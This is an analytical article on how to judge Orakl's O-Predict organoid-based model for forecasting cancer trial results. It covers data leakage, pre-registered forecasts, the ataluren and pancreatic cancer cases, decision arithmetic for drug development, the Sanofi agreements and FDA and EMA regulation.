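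Concr, the maker of the FarrSight-Twin model, has published a comparison of this kind for individual patients. The model was 65.8% accurate on patients from the COMPASS trial, against 47.4% for a conventional biomarker, according to Cambridge Enterprise, the University of Cambridge's commercialisation arm. The AUC was 72.3% for the model and 44.8% for the biomarker. Publishing the comparison makes the result much easier to judge. The biomarker's AUC was below the 50% expected from chance, so it was not difficult to beat. For a trial forecast, the average of past results would be much harder to beat.

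### Keeping published results out of the model

A retrospective test is fair only if the model has no information about the results it is supposed to predict. The most obvious way it could get that information is by being trained on the same trials. Some companies use published results deliberately. In *From data matching to trial-calibrated digital twins in oncology*, Unlearn describes adjusting its model so that its predictions agree with the results of published trials. This is a sensible way to improve forecasts of future trials, but the model would naturally do well if tested on the trials used for the adjustment. Unlearn says it has also checked predictions on data not used to build the model.

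Trial results could also leak into the forecasts in ways that are harder to see. If Orakl based its cutoffs on published response rates, as Tan and colleagues did, a trial's results could enter its forecast through the cutoffs, even though the model never received the trial's PFS. Gustave Roussy takes part in many cancer trials, so some of the patients whose tumours were used to grow Orakl's organoids may have been in the trials the model forecast.

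People can also leak information without meaning to. Suppose Orakl's scientists are choosing organoids for a virtual cohort and know that the trial's median PFS was 6 months. If their first attempt predicts a median of 9 months, they are likely to look for a mistake in the matching, but they probably won't if it predicts 6.

The strictest retrospective test would freeze the whole procedure, including the matching rules and cutoffs, and apply it once to trials it had never used. It would also exclude every other trial of the same treatment from the training data. If the model has been trained on four trials of a chemotherapy combination, holding back the fifth only tests whether it can reproduce the average of the other four.

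Blinding helps as well, and the FarrSight-Twin team used it for four of its eight trials. Howe describes a stronger example from drug safety: researchers tested 27 drugs on a chip containing human liver cells without knowing which ones were toxic. The chip detected 87% of the toxic drugs and flagged none of the safe ones. Orakl could run a similar test if an outside group sent it coded samples of drugs that had already succeeded or failed in trials. Its scientists would forecast the results from the organoids and the description of the patients, without knowing which drug they were testing.

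### Why standard chemotherapy is an easier test

"Most" of 23 trials is at least 12, so at most 11 could have tested mainly newer drugs. The average error is for all 23 trials, so the forecasts could be much less accurate for one type of drug than the other. For example, if the average error was 0.6 months in 18 chemotherapy trials and 1.6 months in five trials of newer drugs, the overall average would still be 0.82 months.

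There are good reasons to expect a difference. Orakl can learn from patients who took standard chemotherapy, but has none who took a customer's new drug. Standard organoids are also better suited to testing chemotherapy than drugs that depend on immune cells or other tissue the organoids lack.

A simple guess can also draw on the results of many past chemotherapy trials, so the organoids have less room to improve on it. New drugs would be harder to forecast for both O-Predict and the simple guess, so O-Predict could have a larger error on them and still be more useful to a customer.

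The best evidence from finished trials would come from drugs that were new when their trials began, especially drugs that looked promising in early trials and then failed. Orakl would have to remove those drugs, and ideally others that work the same way, from the model's training data.

### Fixing forecasts in advance

Prospective forecasts avoid most of these problems because nobody can fit a model to a result that doesn't exist yet. Testing them needn't take many years, because a company can forecast trials that have finished enrolling patients but haven't reported results, and some of those will report within months.

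A useful record of a forecast would name the trial and the version of the model, and give the predicted median PFS and response rate for each arm with a margin of error. It also needs a date that outsiders can check. If a customer wants secrecy, the company can publish a cryptographic hash of the forecast, a short code calculated from the document. The code reveals nothing about the contents, but it would no longer match if the company changed the forecast later.

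The margin of error needs testing too. If Orakl gives 80% ranges, about 80% of the results should fall inside them. Ranges that are too narrow could lead a customer to risk far more on a prediction than is justified.

Howe proposes that, before testing a combined laboratory and computer model, developers specify the decision it will inform, the method it has to beat, the minimum accuracy it must reach, and how serious each kind of error would be. He also wants such systems to decline to answer when the evidence is too weak, and developers to publish how often that happens. This matters for the 23 trials because, if Orakl tried to forecast 30 and left out seven for which it had too few suitable organoids, customers should expect it to be unable to forecast some of their trials too.

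The company must also publish the forecasts it got wrong, because a company that registers ten forecasts and announces only the three that came true would appear to have a perfect record.

Even a complete record of forecasts would take time to become convincing. Nine correct forecasts out of ten would give a 95% confidence interval for accuracy of 55% to 99.7%, and 18 out of 20 would give 68% to 99%. Forecasts for the four Sanofi drugs and Orakl's other planned programmes could provide such a record if the company publishes the results.

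### The prospective predictions in pancreatic cancer

Orakl may already have made some prospective forecasts. Pennic writes that Orakl's 90% accuracy includes "prospective predictions that closely anticipated recent pancreatic cancer trial results". This conflicts with Yesil, who says the 90% is based on retrospective data. Pennic doesn't name the trial or give the forecast's date or the predicted and actual results, so readers can't tell how close the forecast was or whether Orakl made it before the result was public.

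In a conference abstract, *Multi-modal AI modeling to predict clinical trial outcomes*, Robert de Massy, Caron and colleagues used an AI model to compare two kinds of drug for pancreatic cancers with a mutation called KRAS G12D. One kind blocks only the protein made by the mutated gene, and the other, called a pan-RAS inhibitor, blocks many forms of the RAS proteins. Nine of the 14 authors work for Orakl.

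Results from a major trial of a pan-RAS drug came out shortly after the preprint. The phase 3 trial, RASolute 302, compared Revolution Medicines' daraxonrasib with chemotherapy in patients whose advanced pancreatic cancer had already been treated once. Daraxonrasib doubled median overall survival, according to Dana-Farber's *RAS(ON) inhibitor doubles median overall survival* (2026), and the researchers presented the results on 31 May 2026. The drug and timing would fit Pennic's description, but no published account links Orakl's predictions to this trial.

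If the trial was RASolute 302, the winner would have been easy to predict. OncoDaily's *Daraxonrasib Shows Antitumor Activity in Previously Treated RAS-Mutated Pancreatic Cancer* describes an earlier trial of daraxonrasib in similar patients. Median progression-free survival was 8.5 months in patients with the most common group of RAS mutations and 8.1 months among 38 patients with any RAS mutation. The University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center, which led the trial, publicised these results in *RAS inhibitor daraxonrasib demonstrates initial anti-tumor activity in pancreatic cancer* (2026) on 6 May, more than three weeks before the phase 3 presentation.

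Anyone comparing those figures with the 3 to 4 months typical of chemotherapy could have predicted that daraxonrasib would do better by four or five months. With a gap that large, a model with O-Predict's average error would pick the better arm more than 99% of the time.

Predicting the size of the benefit would have been a better test. Results from early trials often look better than those from phase 3, partly because early trials are small and companies are more likely to continue with drugs whose results were good by chance. If Orakl fixed its forecast before the phase 3 results came out, and the forecast was closer to the phase 3 PFS than the early trial's PFS was, that would be good evidence that the organoids add information. An accurate forecast made before daraxonrasib had any results in patients would be even stronger evidence.

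The abstract's comparison could be more revealing than either. If a future trial directly compares a pan-RAS drug with one that blocks only KRAS G12D, forecasters will have no average of similar trials to copy. Organoids are well suited to the question because scientists can test both drugs on samples of the same tumour. Orakl could publish a dated forecast of the difference between the drugs now and later check it against the trial's result.

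### Ataluren and cystic fibrosis

Organoids have a well-known forecasting success outside cancer. Howe writes that, before the phase 3 result, organoid tests correctly predicted that ataluren would fail in cystic fibrosis. The case is encouraging, although the order of events is more complicated than Howe's account suggests.

Cystic fibrosis is an inherited disease caused by faults in CFTR, a protein that lets salt and water pass in and out of cells. Some patients have a mutation that puts a stop signal in the middle of the CFTR gene, so their cells make only part of the protein. Ataluren, also known as PTC124, is meant to make cells ignore the false stop signal. Researchers can test the drug on organoids grown from a patient's bowel by adding a chemical that makes them swell if CFTR works.

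The early trials of ataluren looked promising. *Ataluren*, a review of the drug, reports that half of the 30 children in a phase 2 trial had a significant improvement in the movement of chloride across the lining of the nose. But in *Limited premature termination codon suppression by read-through agents*, Zomer-van Ommen, Vijftigschild and colleagues (2016) tested ataluren on human bowel organoids and couldn't confirm that it restored CFTR. G418, an antibiotic that works in a similar way, had a small effect, so the test could detect at least some improvement.

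By then, the first phase 3 trial had finished. It ran from August 2009 to November 2011 at 36 sites in 11 countries, according to *Chest computed tomography outcomes in a randomized clinical trial in cystic fibrosis*. *Cystic Fibrosis Treatment*, published in 2015, reports that the trial found only a statistically non-significant trend in ataluren's favour. The organoid study therefore can't count as an advance prediction of that trial. It did appear before a second phase 3 trial, presumably the one Howe means, failed in 2017, but by that time the first trial's result had already given people a reason to expect another failure.

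Other laboratory results suggested the opposite. *Therapeutic Opportunities in Overcoming Premature Termination Codons in Epidermolysis Bullosa* reports that some studies found ataluren restored CFTR in organoids and intestinal glands, while others, including tests on mouse organoids, found no benefit. *Synergy between Readthrough and Nonsense Mediated Decay Inhibition* notes that the drug had worked in mice that made unusually large amounts of the faulty human gene's product, but not in human organoids. The correct experiments are easy to identify now that the trial is over, but a forecaster in 2015 would have needed a reason to trust one set of results over the other.

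Even so, the human organoids gave the correct forecast when the phase 2 trial and the mouse results had been misleading. That makes the forecast more useful than one that agreed with what everyone already expected.

Drug response is also easier to predict in cystic fibrosis than in cancer. Cystic fibrosis comes from a single faulty protein, and the swelling test measures whether that protein works. The link between cell death in a dish and months of progression-free survival is much less direct.

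Predicting the size of a benefit is hard even in cystic fibrosis. Howe describes a study of patients who had the same common mutation and took an effective three-drug combination. How much their organoids swelled didn't predict how much each patient improved. In another study, the patients whose organoids responded most did no better individually than those whose organoids responded least, but across the whole group, stronger organoid responses went with larger improvements in lung function and in the salt content of sweat. The group result is more relevant to Orakl, which has to predict a median rather than each patient's outcome.

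## Using a forecast to decide what to do with a drug

A drugmaker can use a trial forecast to decide whether to run the trial, which patients to enrol, which drugs to combine, or whether to buy the rights to another company's drug. Mistakes are more serious in some of these decisions than in others, so a forecast that is good enough for one may be too weak for another. Howe similarly argues that an organoid test has to suit a particular decision, in a defined group of patients and within a set time.

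### Starting or stopping a trial

Suppose that 1,000 cancer drugs are about to enter trials and 5% of them would succeed, which is close to the real approval rate. A company gets a forecast for every drug and runs trials only for those forecast to succeed. If the forecasts have 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, the company will run trials for 40 of the 50 drugs that would succeed, but also for 190 of the 950 that would fail.

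| | No forecast | 80% sensitivity and specificity | 90% sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs that enter trials | 1,000 | 230 | 140 |
| Good drugs among them | 50 | 40 | 45 |
| Chance that a drug in trials succeeds | 5% | 17% | 32% |
| Good drugs dropped | 0 | 10 | 5 |

A drug with a positive forecast is more than three times as likely to succeed as the average drug if the forecast is the weaker one, and more than six times as likely if it is the stronger one. Most positive forecasts are still wrong in both cases, because bad drugs outnumber good ones by 19 to 1.

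Whether avoiding failed programmes justifies losing some good drugs depends on how much a success is worth. Suppose taking a drug through trials costs $50 million on average, including drugs that stop early, and a success brings in $1 billion. Without forecasts, the company breaks even. With the weaker forecast, it avoids 770 programmes, which saves $38.5 billion, but loses 10 good drugs worth $10 billion in total. The net gain is $28.5 billion, or $28.5 million for each of the 1,000 drugs it started with, which is far more than a forecast is likely to cost.

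If a success brings in $4 billion instead, the 10 lost drugs are worth $40 billion, more than the company saved. A drug with a negative forecast still has a 1.3% chance of success, which is worth $52 million, slightly more than the $50 million it costs to find out whether the drug works. That company should not drop a drug because of a negative forecast from the weaker model.

For this decision, the forecast has to accurately predict how much better the drug is than the standard treatment. A drug that adds two weeks of progression-free survival is better, but its trial will probably fail. Orakl's published tests don't give a sensitivity or specificity for distinguishing successful new drugs from failures, so a customer can't know which column of the table applies.

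Companies will also find it hard to learn from forecasts that wrongly predict failure, because nobody runs the trial that could show the drug works. A wrongly positive forecast is easier to detect because the trial goes ahead and fails. To measure how many good drugs it misses, Orakl needs some customers to run trials despite a negative forecast.

A forecast can be more persuasive later in development, when the drug's chances are better. About 35.5% of cancer drugs that reach phase 3 win approval. If a forecast had 80% sensitivity and specificity, a drug's chance of approval would rise to 69% after a positive forecast and fall to 12% after a negative one. But by then the company has phase 2 results, and these figures hold only if the forecast adds information those results don't already contain.

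### Choosing the patients

A drug that works in a fifth of patients can fail in a trial that enrols everyone. If the company selected patients using a marker with 80% sensitivity and specificity, half of those enrolled would respond. It would have to screen about 313 people to enrol 100, and the marker would exclude one in five of those who could have benefited. If regulators approved the drug only for patients with the marker, those excluded patients might never get it.

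The forecast has to identify patients who benefit from this drug in particular. Selecting patients by a marker of slow-growing cancer would lengthen progression-free survival (PFS) in both arms of a trial and leave the difference between them about the same. In a single-arm trial, the longer PFS could look like a success, and the company might pay for a phase 3 trial because of it.

Growing an organoid from every candidate patient would take too long. The Gustave Roussy team needed a median of six weeks, a large part of the three to four months before the cancer typically progresses in patients on second-line pancreatic cancer treatment. It is more practical to find the marker in stored organoids, as Pennic says Orakl does, and then have hospitals check patients for it with a quick genetic test.

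Searching a small collection of organoids for markers produces many false leads. If researchers check 1,000 genes that are unrelated to a drug's effect, about 50 will pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance by chance. A wrong marker could make a good drug fail its trial by excluding the patients it helps. Orakl can reduce this risk by confirming each marker on organoids it didn't use in the search, preferably from another hospital.

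### Choosing a combination

Most cancer patients take several drugs together, and Orakl markets O-Predict as a way to design combinations, according to 1stOncology. Organoids suit this well because a laboratory can test many drug pairs on the same tumour.

Two drugs can make a useful pair without strengthening each other. If each works on 30% of tumours, the pair could work on anything from 30% (if they are the same tumours) to 60% (if none overlap). If the two responses are unrelated, the figure is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. A company can measure the overlap by testing each drug on a large collection of lab-grown tumours, without testing the pair.

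To find out whether the drugs also interact, researchers compare the pair's effect with the effect they would expect if the drugs acted independently. If one drug leaves 60% of cells alive and the other leaves 50%, the two together should leave 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. A result of 15% means the drugs strengthen each other, and 45% means they interfere with each other.

Researchers can't test every pair of drugs on every patient's cells. The Gustave Roussy panel of 25 drugs contains 300 possible pairs. Testing them all at three concentrations of each drug, with three wells per mixture, would take 8,100 wells and about 6 million cells, at least 15 times as many cells as the team grew for each patient. Researchers have to choose the pairs most likely to work, or use a model to choose them.

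The main danger is that a drug combination works well in a dish but is too toxic for patients. If both drugs damage the bone marrow, doctors may have to reduce the doses, and a forecast based on full doses will be too optimistic. The opposite mistake is to abandon a drug because it does little alone, when it would have worked with the right partner.

### Buying the rights to a drug

A company that buys rights to a drug pays before it knows whether the drug will work. In 2022 the cancer drug company Exelixis agreed to pay Sairopa $40 million upfront, plus $70 million in near-term milestone payments, for the option to license a drug called ADU-1805 later, according to Freshfields (2022), the law firm that advised Sairopa. The upfront payment equals 80% of all the money Orakl has raised.

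Prices can go much higher. Sanofi's collaboration with Regeneron on four early-stage immunology programmes includes a $1 billion upfront payment (Taylor, 2026, *Sanofi pays Dupixent partner Regeneron $1B upfront for 4 early-stage assets*).

A buyer's forecast has to be better than the seller's judgement, because the seller usually knows more about the drug. If owners mostly sell drugs they have lost faith in, a drug for sale might have a 2% chance of success instead of 5%. A positive forecast from a method with 80% sensitivity and specificity would then be right only 7.5% of the time, rising to 15.5% if both were 90%.

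A buyer who compares many drugs should also expect the one with the best forecast to do worse than predicted. Suppose a company forecasts 20 drugs, none of which lengthens PFS. If the errors in the predicted benefit are independent and have a standard deviation of 1.45 months, as O-Predict's published error would imply for two independent arms, the best-looking drug will appear to add 2.7 months on average. The buyer should therefore retest that drug on new organoids before paying.

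### The Sanofi agreements

Orakl took on some of this risk in July 2026. It signed two agreements that gave it exclusive rights to four of Sanofi's cancer drugs, European Biotechnology reports. The company didn't disclose the drugs' targets, types or stages of development, the cancers they are meant to treat, the financial terms or the precise scope of the rights.

Orakl's "exclusive rights" could be a full licence to develop and sell the drugs, or only a period to study them before deciding whether to go further. Stanciuc describes the agreements as rights to test the drugs, which could mean the latter.

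Sanofi's reasons for letting the drugs go are also unclear. Citeline's *Tech Transfer Roundup* notes that Sanofi has been moving investment from cancer to immunology and inflammation, although it still looks for promising early-stage cancer drugs. A company that changes strategy can let good drugs go, so these four may have better prospects than drugs dropped after poor results.

Customers who buy a forecast may keep the result secret, but if Orakl starts trials of its own, outsiders should eventually see how they went. Orakl would also lose its own money on a bad forecast, which gives it a stronger reason to be honest with itself about weak results. That incentive would be weaker if Orakl paid little upfront, because it could then drop a drug without losing much.

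Four drugs are too few to settle much by counting approvals. If all four are about to enter trials with positive forecasts, the chances are:

| | Each drug's chance of approval | At least one approval | No approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts are useless | 5% | 19% | 81% |
| 80% sensitivity and specificity | 17% | 53% | 47% |
| 90% sensitivity and specificity | 32% | 79% | 21% |

One approval would be modest evidence for the method, and four failures would be modest evidence against it. A failure caused by side effects or a lack of money would be a poor test of the forecast.

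Response rates would be more informative and would arrive sooner. If Orakl published a forecast of a 30% response rate before a trial of 30 patients, and two or fewer responded, the forecast would almost certainly be wrong, because a drug with a true rate of 30% would do that badly only 0.2% of the time. If nine responded, the result would match the forecast, but the true rate could still be anywhere from 15% to 49%. The strongest evidence for the method would be a drug that had disappointed Sanofi in one group of patients and then succeeded in a different group that Orakl had named in advance.

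The first response rates could come within two or three years if any of the drugs is ready for patients, and considerably later if not. Approvals would take much longer. The US Food and Drug Administration, or FDA, estimates that a drug takes 10 to 12 years to get from discovery to patients.

### Failures outside the tumour

Howe cites an analysis of 174 phase 2 and 3 failures, across all diseases, for which companies had given a cause. Safety problems or lack of efficacy accounted for 132 of them (76%), but the review doesn't separate the two. If safety accounted for a third of the 132, efficacy accounted for about half of all the failures, and a perfect tumour forecast could have prevented at most that half. The share for cancer drugs may be different.

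The earlier base-rate example is too generous because it treats every failure as one the forecast could detect. Suppose instead that 30% of the 950 bad drugs work against tumours but fail for other reasons. A forecast with 90% sensitivity and specificity for efficacy would be positive for 45 of the 50 good drugs, about 70 that don't work, and nearly 260 that work but fail anyway. Only 12% of the drugs with positive forecasts would succeed, compared with 32% in the earlier example.

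Side effects are the clearest example of what tumour organoids can't show. Researchers gave six volunteers TGN1412, an antibody that activates T cells, at 0.2% of the dose that animal tests had suggested was safe. Within 90 minutes, all six had a life-threatening immune reaction. Tests on tumour cells growing alone in a gel would not have predicted it. They also can't detect damage to the heart or liver, so a company needs other methods for that.

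Lab-grown tumours provide only some of the information needed to choose a dose. Scientists can use them to find the concentration that kills a tumour's cells, but not whether a patient can tolerate enough of the drug to reach it. The tests also don't account for patients skipping doses or taking breaks when they feel ill.

A drug can fail commercially because a rival succeeds or because its owner changes priorities, as Sanofi did when it moved towards immunology. Orakl's organoids can help a company assess rivals, but they can't predict a change in priorities. Orakl's 2024 release lists spotting "competitive threats" among their uses, and a company could test a rival's drug alongside its own to see which works better.

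### Moving into lung and gastric cancer

Orakl will have to redo much of its work for lung and gastric tumours. Zhao and colleagues explain that different cancers, and even subtypes of the same cancer, may need very different culture conditions. Changing those conditions can change how cells respond to drugs, so Orakl will need new cutoffs for calling an organoid sensitive and new comparisons with patients. The prognosis score will also need new weights, because the mutations and earlier treatments that matter in lung cancer differ from those that matter in bowel cancer.

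The patient data may take longest to collect. Orakl's 2024 study had 155 organoids but usable PFS data for only 53 patients. At that rate, Orakl would need about 155 lung organoids to get data for another 53 patients, which would require about 310 tumour samples if half of them grow. It would then have to wait for those patients' cancers to progress.

Fluid that collects around the lungs or in the abdomen may be easier to sample. It often contains tumour cells and immune cells, and doctors can draw it off with a needle more than once. Zhao and colleagues recommend keeping samples cold and adding protective antioxidants such as N-acetylcysteine. The laboratory would have to wash these out before testing platinum drugs, a common treatment for both cancers.

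Immunotherapy is the larger obstacle because standard organoids lack immune cells. Many patients with advanced lung or gastric cancer receive immunotherapy, often with chemotherapy, so both arms of a trial are likely to include it.

Orakl could estimate the effect of immunotherapy from patient records and use organoids only for the drug that the trial adds. If it estimates from the records that median PFS in the control arm will be 7 months, and from the organoids that the new drug cuts the rate of progression by 30%, the forecast with the new drug is 7 ÷ 0.7, or 10 months, assuming a constant rate. This works only if the new drug does not affect the immune response. A drug that weakened T cells could cancel its own benefit, and the organoids would not show this effect.

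The alternative is to add immune cells to the organoids. Zhao and colleagues note that laboratories mostly judge organoids by their appearance and genes, and have no agreed way to check whether the organoids interact with immune cells as the original tumour did. Without such a check, Orakl couldn't tell whether an immunotherapy failed in a test because of the tumour or because of the culture. In lung cancer, it would be safer to start with drugs that block a growth signal inside the cancer cell.

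Adding hospitals also creates difficulties. Howe argues that success at one site isn't enough and recommends that several laboratories test the same samples and compare results. Orakl could send identical frozen organoids to its planned American and British teams before combining their data with results from Paris.

### How regulators treat this evidence

A drugmaker doesn't need a regulator's permission to use a forecast when deciding which drug to fund. Regulators become involved when a company submits the forecast or the organoid results as evidence. In the United States, a 2022 law made clear that companies can use alternatives to animal tests to support an application to begin trials in people.

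In April 2025 the FDA published a plan to reduce animal testing. In March 2026 it followed with a draft guidance on how to validate the alternatives, *General Considerations for the Use of New Approach Methodologies in Drug Development*. The alternatives include organoids and computer models, according to the FDA's announcement. The agency asks companies to define what they will use a method for and to show that it reflects human biology, is technically reliable and helps with a regulatory decision. A method doesn't have to be fully validated before the agency will consider it, but reviewers will weigh it alongside everything else they know about the drug.

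The draft is mainly about toxicity. Its examples include choosing doses and deciding how closely to monitor patients, and it doesn't cover drug discovery. Companies must submit laboratory evidence of how a drug works before they can start a trial. Organoid results could form part of that evidence, which is a much smaller role than predicting whether the trial will succeed.

The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2026) told the agency that its definition of these methods was narrower than earlier ones and that companies need clearer instructions on how to define a method's use. It also suggested that the agency concentrate on laboratory methods, because other rules cover computer models. O-Predict combines the two, so a company that submitted O-Predict's forecasts might have to satisfy both sets of rules.

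For the computer model, the relevant document is FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), also a draft. It sets out seven steps, from defining the question to deciding whether the model is adequate, and recommends more evidence for riskier uses. It excludes drug discovery and internal matters such as allocating resources, unless they affect patients' safety or the reliability of a study. It would cover using O-Predict to replace a trial's control arm, but probably not using it to rank possible investments.

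A company can also ask the FDA to qualify a tool, which means the agency accepts it for a stated purpose in drug development. By April 2026 the agency had qualified its first AI-based tool (FDA, 2026). It also made its ISTAND programme for new kinds of tools permanent (Cobb, 2026, *FDA Releases Retrospective Report on Roadmap to Reduce Animal Testing*). Orakl could seek qualification for a narrow purpose, such as selecting patients for trials of one type of drug.

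The FDA has also proposed fewer animal safety studies for some cancer drugs, including antibodies. In September 2026 it issued a rule recognising cell-based tests and computer models as nonclinical evidence. But the agency's *New Approach Methodologies (NAMs)* states that the rule doesn't change FDA standards of evidence, so a company still has to show in patients that its drug works.

In Europe, Directive 2010/63 requires researchers to use a recognised alternative to animal tests where one exists. The European Medicines Agency can qualify a new method for a stated use, and in 2022 it did so for a method from Unlearn, the digital-twin company. Unlearn's model predicts how each patient would do on the control treatment, and statisticians use the prediction to make the trial's result more precise. The trial may then need fewer patients, but it still has a randomised control group.
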